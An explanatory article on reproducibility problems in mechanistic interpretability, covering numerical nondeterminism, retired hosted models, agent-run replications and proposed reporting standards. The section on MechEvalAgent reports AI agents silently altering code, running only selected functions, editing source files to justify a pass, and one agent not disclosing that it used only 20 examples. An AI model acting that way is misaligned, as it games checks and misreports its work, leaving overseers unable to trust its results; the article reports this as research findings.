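Computers store activations with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 to it gives 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and the result is rounded down. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* and show that FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same sum in both orders.

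They also tested how much this matters for generated text. Four models answered competition mathematics questions from AIME 2024, always choosing the most probable next token. Yuan and colleagues ran each model with two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, for 12 configurations in all. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across them, in percentage points:

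| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 9.15 points is a difference of about three answers. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, so a small numerical difference has more chances to change a word and everything after it. In one configuration, the top two candidates for the next word were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points.

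Rounding can also change which parts of a mixture-of-experts model process a token. These models send each token to a few of their subnetworks, so a tiny numerical difference can change which ones are selected. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, in half precision, the library's output scores for one such model, Mixtral, differed from the original implementation's by an error with a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends skipping the library's weight processing to reduce this error.

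TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have a cut-off too, so rounding could turn a borderline feature on or off. The tests by Yuan and colleagues don't show how often this happens, because they measured text and word probabilities rather than features. SAELens's developers warn that SAEs often train poorly in BF16, for reasons they don't know. They also removed a setting that forces deterministic calculations because it caused errors on GPUs, according to the changelog. Fixing the seed in such a library makes the random choices repeatable, but rounding may still differ between runs.

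### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same explanation

Researchers often set an explainer's temperature to zero so that it always chooses the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts when it was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

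A server groups requests from different users into batches, and the size of a batch affects how the server splits up each sum, so other users' requests can change the rounding in yours. A more common explanation, given by Yuan and colleagues, is that GPUs run many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, because the calculations a language model uses to generate text normally give identical results when the whole batch is the same. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also treats the common explanation as incomplete.

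The evidence favours the second account for text generation. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant calculations with versions that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is compatible with the results from Yuan and colleagues, who deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware. In a speed test with a smaller model, generation with the replacement calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

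Researchers who run an open model themselves can use this fix, but users of a commercial service can't control the batch. Setting a seed doesn't help either, because it controls random sampling, which temperature zero has already removed. An explanation of ten or twenty tokens has fewer chances to diverge than an essay about Feynman, but an explainer that reasons first may write thousands of tokens before giving its explanation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats nondeterminism as a shift in token probabilities. If a scorer uses these probabilities, such a shift could change the score even if the scorer's words stay the same.

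### Explainers and scorers that disappear

A provider can also replace a hosted model while keeping its name. Neuronpedia lists two explanations for feature 14492 of a GPT-2 dictionary, "specific numerical values" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and a longer one about weights, counts and measures from GPT-4o mini. The feature's page gives no dated version for either model. OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo under that name, so the label doesn't identify the exact explainer.

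Some model names are designed to point to different versions over time. For example, `chatgpt-4o-latest` followed the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI scheduled the end of access to it through its programming interface (API) for February 16, 2026, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Dated versions don't change, but OpenAI eventually shuts them down too. Its *Deprecations* page records an April 22, 2026 announcement that older GPT versions would shut down. *Deprecation notice*, a forum copy of the email to customers, gives those versions three to six months before shutdown. After a model's shutdown date, all requests for the model through the standard API fail.

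GPT-4o, the best of the six explainers that Puri and colleagues compared, will shut down on January 14, 2027, according to a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum. After that, nobody will be able to repeat their GPT-4o experiment through OpenAI's standard API. Their Llama explainers are easier to preserve because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

Interface changes can stop old code from working even when a replacement model exists. OpenAI's early models used the Completions API, which continues a given text, while the later Chat Completions API takes a list of messages. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that `text-davinci-003` and other completion models would be unavailable from January 4, 2024. It named `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` as the substitute for `text-davinci-003` and said that no further public models were planned for the Completions API. A scorer written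 for the Completions API can switch to the substitute, which is a different model, but it needs rewriting to use a newer one.

OpenAI's automated-interpretability repository contains the code behind the first automated explanations of GPT-2 neurons. The index Ecosyste.ms recorded the repository's last update as March 6, 2024, two months after those models became unavailable, and counted 15 open issues in September 2024. These figures don't show whether the code still runs, but they suggest that anyone rerunning it should expect to make some repairs.

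### What happens when AI agents repeat the work

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well interpretability research holds up when it is rerun. MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents built on Claude Code, checked 30 projects: ten AI-run replications of established papers, ten AI-run studies of open questions and ten human-written code repositories. The agents ran the code, repeated the experiments without access to the original report, and tested the findings on new models or data. They filled in yes-or-no checklists, and a project passed an item only if it passed in all three runs.

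More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item. Some were missing packages, and others required a model's internal data to have a different shape. One human-written repository was incompatible with a library's interface, another contained a damaged notebook file, and a third had no code for two of the analyses in its paper.

The 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were wrong. Some items concern code quality, such as needless repetition, and AI agents produced two thirds of the projects. The rule for passing is also strict. If each run had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound item, and the runs were independent, at least one of three runs would fail it 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³).

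Rerunning an experiment can reveal problems that reading its report can't. An AI agent studied how GPT-2 predicts acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the outputs of its circuit and those of the full model. When MechEvalAgent replicated the experiment, it got 0.72. The original agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which the agent didn't disclose in its report, while MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used all the examples. If this is an ordinary correlation across examples, its standard error with 20 examples is about 0.13, so the difference between the two results is unremarkable. The undisclosed choice of examples is more serious, and the human reviewer missed it.

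Bai and colleagues also had human experts check the projects with the same lists. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts identified, plus 51 that they had missed. Its answers agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't see or couldn't run the code. However, the experts co-wrote the paper, and only one of them reviewed each project. The agents also sometimes ran only selected functions or silently altered their copy of the code, despite instructions to rerun it exactly, and in early tests they occasionally edited the source files to justify a pass.

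Wang, Fang and colleagues tested the reverse task, in which the agent carries out the research. Their system, Mechanist, has a library of 32 interpretability methods and agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments, verify results and revise the work. They had Mechanist, Claude Code and an earlier system called AI-Scientist reproduce experiments from 16 papers. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 judged the results separately, and Mechanist was rated the most reliable of the three.

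That comparison ranks the agents rather than the papers. If an agent fails to reproduce a result, the original claim may be wrong, the description may be incomplete, a library may have changed, or the agent may have made a mistake. Someone has to inspect the code and outputs to identify the cause. A successful rerun may still repeat the original's flaws. In its own research, Mechanist also checks whether supported conclusions hold with other methods, datasets or models.

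An agent may also know the published answer from its training data. In one of the replications that MechEvalAgent checked, an AI agent studied the well-known circuit for indirect object identification and concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But the agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the correct name, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent memorised the original work's conclusion.

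## What to record and report so that a claim can be tested again

Two studies of the same behaviour can disagree simply because they used different methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Readers can spot such a mismatch only if papers report their methods in detail.

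### What the proposed standards ask for

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist for explanation scores. It covers the text corpus (name, size and subject matter), the number of examples and how researchers chose them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They also ask researchers who used a single draw to report that as a limitation. The checklist omits the scorer, the prompts, the SAE's training seed and the software versions, so two studies with identical checklist entries could have used different scorers.

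Van der Ben and colleagues' Stability Check requires several complete runs that differ in one factor. They recommend changing the draw, which takes the fewest resources to repeat and is often the least stable factor. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of top-scoring features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance (a lift of at least 2). They treat a pass as a minimum condition for comparing papers, since it doesn't show that the scores are valid.

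For dictionaries, Song and colleagues recommend reporting PW-MCC (the average cosine similarity of matched features) alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They address this to people who develop SAE designs, run benchmarks or publish shared dictionaries, and they set no minimum score. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend taking at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. Researchers would find a circuit on each sample, then report the average overlap between circuits and how much the circuit error varies. They suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8.

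Liu reports how similar dictionaries are relative to random ones. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* extends this to every stability score, with a separate random baseline for each measure. It also recommends checking whether features fire similarly on new text, and testing against known features or on a practical task.

Barez and colleagues make the broadest proposal. They would judge a method by whether its importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, how stable its findings are, whether the components it identifies are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use its explanations. For SAEs, they also ask for the shares of dead and duplicate features.

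### Which thresholds have support

Only two of the thresholds in common use follow from a calculation or a measurement. The others are conventions.

| Threshold | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ICC of at least 0.5 | guideline for reliability research | no evidence that conclusions become sound at this value |
| Lift of at least 2 | convention from research on feature selection | random lists often pass |
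| Circuit overlap of at least 0.8 | tentative suggestion | very small or all-inclusive circuits can pass |
| Cosine of at least 0.7 for a match | convention, far above the random value | matched features can fire on different text |
| Similarity above a random baseline | calculation or simulation | says nothing about usefulness |
| Chanin's smallest reliable difference | measured noise in a benchmark | applies only to the setup measured |

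The ICC threshold comes from a 2016 guideline by Koo and Li in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*, and it may be high enough for some purposes but too low for others. A report should also include the ICC's confidence interval, because the estimate is uncertain. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the explainer on Pythia, simulation scores passed the threshold with an ICC of 0.57, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 0.73.

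The lift threshold is too easy to pass because one shared feature is enough. With 250 features, two random top-ten lists share at least one feature 34% of the time. With 1,000 features, one shared feature gives a lift of about 10. It would be clearer to state how many of the ten features reappeared.

A search that keeps every edge always gets an overlap of 1 between circuits, so a report of overlap has to include the circuits' size and error.

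A random baseline has a sounder basis, but there is more than one way to correct for it. Liu divides by the baseline. An alternative measures how much of the distance from the baseline to perfect agreement the dictionaries cover:

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

By this measure, Liu's arithmetic model scores 0.61 and Pythia-410M scores 0.44 to 0.50, but Pythia-410M ranks higher when each score is divided by its baseline. This is another reason to report both the raw score and the baseline.

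### Whether anyone requires these reports

No conference, benchmark or software library appears to require any of these standards. Lan and colleagues write that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach. Barez and colleagues observed in November 2026 that papers often underreport reproducibility. SAEBench can score a single trained dictionary, so a new design can get a full set of results from one seed.

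Biology has a precedent in MIAME, which lists the minimum information that researchers must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Lan and colleagues want interpretability guidelines to develop from a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, where anyone could propose revisions. They warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

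### Matching the test to the claim

Repeating everything would be expensive and often unnecessary. The wording of a claim determines what has to stay the same and what has to change:

| Claim | What to repeat | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 5923 fires on percent signs | the same dictionary on new text, with several draws | a text search, and rival descriptions |
| The model represents percentages | SAEs with other seeds, and a method that uses no SAE | the same model with random weights |
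| SAE design A is better than B | training of both designs with several seeds | noise in repeated tests of one dictionary |
| A circuit chooses the right name | the search, with resampled prompts, other templates and other settings | random circuits of the same size |
| Amplifying a feature makes the model write about percentages | the intervention, on new prompts and at several strengths | random directions, and effects on other behaviours |

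A claim about one feature in a published dictionary can be retested without training a new SAE, unless the claim implies that the feature would reappear in one.

To support a claim that a concept is present, researchers also need to check how many true cases the feature misses. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that may not fire on "short" because a more specific feature fires instead. This failure, called absorption, doesn't show up in a list of texts where the feature fires. Researchers can find it by looking for texts where a simple classifier for the same concept responds strongly but the feature doesn't. A concept can also be present in the model even if a particular dictionary has no feature for it.

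For a circuit, the effect of changing the settings should be tested separately. Barez and colleagues measure sensitivity as the gap between the highest and lowest results divided by the mean. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings for the Greater-Than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Six gave a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20 and one gave 0.41, for a sensitivity of 0.96. Without the 0.41 result, the sensitivity is 0.05, so reporting all seven values is more informative than reporting only the sensitivity.

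Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the intervention. They added random noise to GPT-2's token embeddings at nine strengths, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. A circuit found at one strength may therefore not describe what happens at another.

Claims about an intervention's effect need evidence that the effect is specific. Barez and colleagues divide the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If the target changes by 0.6 and each of four controls by 0.1, specificity is 0.6. Dropping two controls raises it to 0.75 without changing the intervention, so researchers should choose the controls before they see the results.

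*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that a label based on a feature's strongest examples may describe when the feature is active rather than what it causes. The paper also searches many features for the largest difference between two sets of texts. To guard against false positives, it shuffles the texts between the sets, records the largest difference for any feature after each shuffle, and compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima.

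A hedged claim needs the same kind of test as the plain version. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. It put hedged claims such as "may encode" in the same category as their plain versions, but recorded lower confidence. By that rule, "this feature may cause refusals" still requires an intervention.

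### How far the claim is meant to reach

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what a finding about one language model implies about others. Trott defines a model instance by the language model's architecture, starting weights and training data. Most seed experiments on SAEs keep the language model fixed and change only the SAE, so even perfect agreement between the SAEs supports a claim about only one model instance.

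A finding can carry over to another instance in five ways:

- **Function.** Some component does the same job.
- **Position.** It sits at a similar depth.
- **Development.** It appears at a similar point in training.
- **Relation.** It interacts with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration.** It occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott compared the position and development of attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M they usually formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, so a claim that named the layer could fail in the same model trained with a different seed.

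The training curves of different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The similar timing is more convincing. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that the heads have the same function.

Applying the framework to feature 5923 separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first, "Feature 5923 in this dictionary fires on percent signs", is about one file. Testing the second, "SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B usually learn a feature for percent signs", requires SAEs trained with other seeds. The third, "Small language models represent percent signs in their middle layers", is about both function and position, and testing it requires other language models.

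### A record for one claim

The record below is for an invented study of the narrowest claim about feature 5923. The dictionary details are real, but the file names, hashes and dates are made up. A hash is a code computed from a file's contents, so a changed file has a different hash.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | feature 5923 fires on percent signs whatever the topic; this dictionary only |
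| Subject model | google/gemma-2-2b, revision 4d05…c81e; 32-bit; no weight processing |
| SAE | Gemma Scope, residual stream after layer 16; 16,384 features; JumpReLU with saved thresholds; file hash 7be2…90af |
| SAE training seed | unpublished; reportedly shared by all Gemma Scope SAEs |
| Software and hardware | TransformerLens 3.0.0, Transformers 5.0.0; full package list in env.txt; one H100 GPU, batch size 16 |
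| Corpus | Pile without copyrighted parts, file hash 18dc…4b73; 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens; start token included, its activations ignored |
| Draws | five, with seeds 11 to 15; each has 40 snippets of 32 tokens, sampled at random from all firings; snippets in draws.csv |
| Explainer prompt | "Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which a feature fired. Describe what they have in common in at most ten words. If there is no pattern, say so." The snippets follow, one per line |
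| Explainer | gpt-4o-2024-08-06; temperature 0; run on 12 November 2026 |
| Scorer | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, revision a93e…5d10; local copy; run on 13 November 2026; full prompt in score.txt |
| Test texts | 200 per draw, none of them shown to the explainer; includes percent signs in code and percentages written as words |
| Raw outputs | every explanation, scorer answer and activation, including failed replies, in outputs.jsonl; file hash e620…17fa |

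The record includes the snippets because a seed alone may not recover them. The same seed can produce a different sample if the order of texts in the corpus changes or if the library that generates random numbers is updated. The record lists the training seed as "unpublished" so that readers don't think the study forgot to include it. Neuronpedia's page lists both JumpReLU and ReLU, so the SAE entry includes the correct one.

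### Relabelling a feature and saving a model's answers

When a label changes, the library should keep the old one and add the new one as a separate entry. Each entry should record the SAE's file hash, the explainer, prompt, draw and date, and the reason for the change, such as a new explainer or a correction. Another field can identify the label the library currently recommends. Anyone reading an older paper can then find the label its researchers saw.

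Analyses of many features also need a dated copy of the full set of labels. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have a quirk and calculates what share of up to 150 highly ranked features are relevant to it, leaving out features without a Neuronpedia label. Suppose 30 of the 150 have no label and 12 of the other 120 are relevant, so the share is 10%. If Neuronpedia then labels the missing 30 and six of them are relevant, the share becomes 18 out of 150, or 12%, even though the model and the dictionary haven't changed.

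Hosted models create a deadline, because the test for explanation drift compares answers from the old and new explainers. Before a model such as GPT-4o shuts down, its users should:

1. Save every prompt and raw reply, including refusals and badly formatted answers, with word probabilities if the service provides them.
2. Choose a fixed sample of features and run the old model on it several times.
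3. Run the replacement on exactly the same inputs.
4. Save both sets of answers with the real activations.

For a scorer, the saved inputs should include the explanations and test texts. Other researchers can then recalculate the old scores, look for errors and compare a new scorer's outputs with the old ones, but they can't run the old model on new inputs. If researchers also use, from the start, a second explainer with downloadable weights, at least one part of the experiment stays fully repeatable.

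### Objections to required stability reports

The most practical objection to retraining with several seeds is the compute it requires. Song and colleagues exempt one-off applied studies that use an established SAE design, because longer training or a wider search over settings may be a better use of the budget. Such a study should then name the missing measurement as a limitation. Barez and colleagues put the training of cross-layer transcoders, a set of networks that together cover every layer, at about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 9B. Three seeds would take more than 11,500 hours.

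This is a good reason to excuse an applied study from retraining, but not from cheap checks. Generating five explanations for each of 250 features would cost about 25 cents at the rate that Paulo and colleagues reported, plus the cost of scoring. The publisher of a shared dictionary could measure its seed stability once for all users. Testing other seeds of the language model is harder, because most developers release only one. Trott grants that this makes the question difficult but replies that it is no less important, and points to open model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2.

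A second concern is that stability scores favour common features. Song and colleagues acknowledge that features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours may be less consistent, so researchers could overlook them. Requiring stability scores could make this worse by rewarding dictionaries that drop such features. Suppose the common 80% of a dictionary's features have an average similarity of 0.9 between runs and the rare 20% average 0.5, so the overall score is 0.82. Replacing the rare features with near-copies of common ones could raise the score to 0.9, although the dictionary would cover fewer concepts.

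Song and colleagues report stability separately for each range of firing frequency, which makes this trade-off visible. Reporting the share of duplicates also shows it. Researchers shouldn't discard features just because their stability falls below a threshold. If a feature for a rare dangerous behaviour appears in one run out of five, its low stability is a reason to test it directly on examples of the behaviour.

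Another objection is that an intervention can work without a stable feature. If adding a certain vector reliably stops a model from revealing passwords, the effect is real even if no other SAE contains that vector. Results from Ghosh and colleagues support treating usefulness and reproducibility as distinct. In one setting, an SAE trained on 25 million tokens classified texts from a single feature slightly better than the reference trained on 500 million (0.716 against 0.673). Yet fewer than half of the features in an L1 dictionary trained on 50 million tokens had a match in its reference.

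The objection is right about the vector's effect. Testing that effect requires new prompts and checks for side effects, but not a second SAE. However, the effect doesn't justify calling the vector "the model's password feature", because that name implies something about how the model works. Stability also matters in practice when the developer updates the model, because the old vector may stop working and the user will need to know whether a newly trained SAE is likely to provide a replacement.
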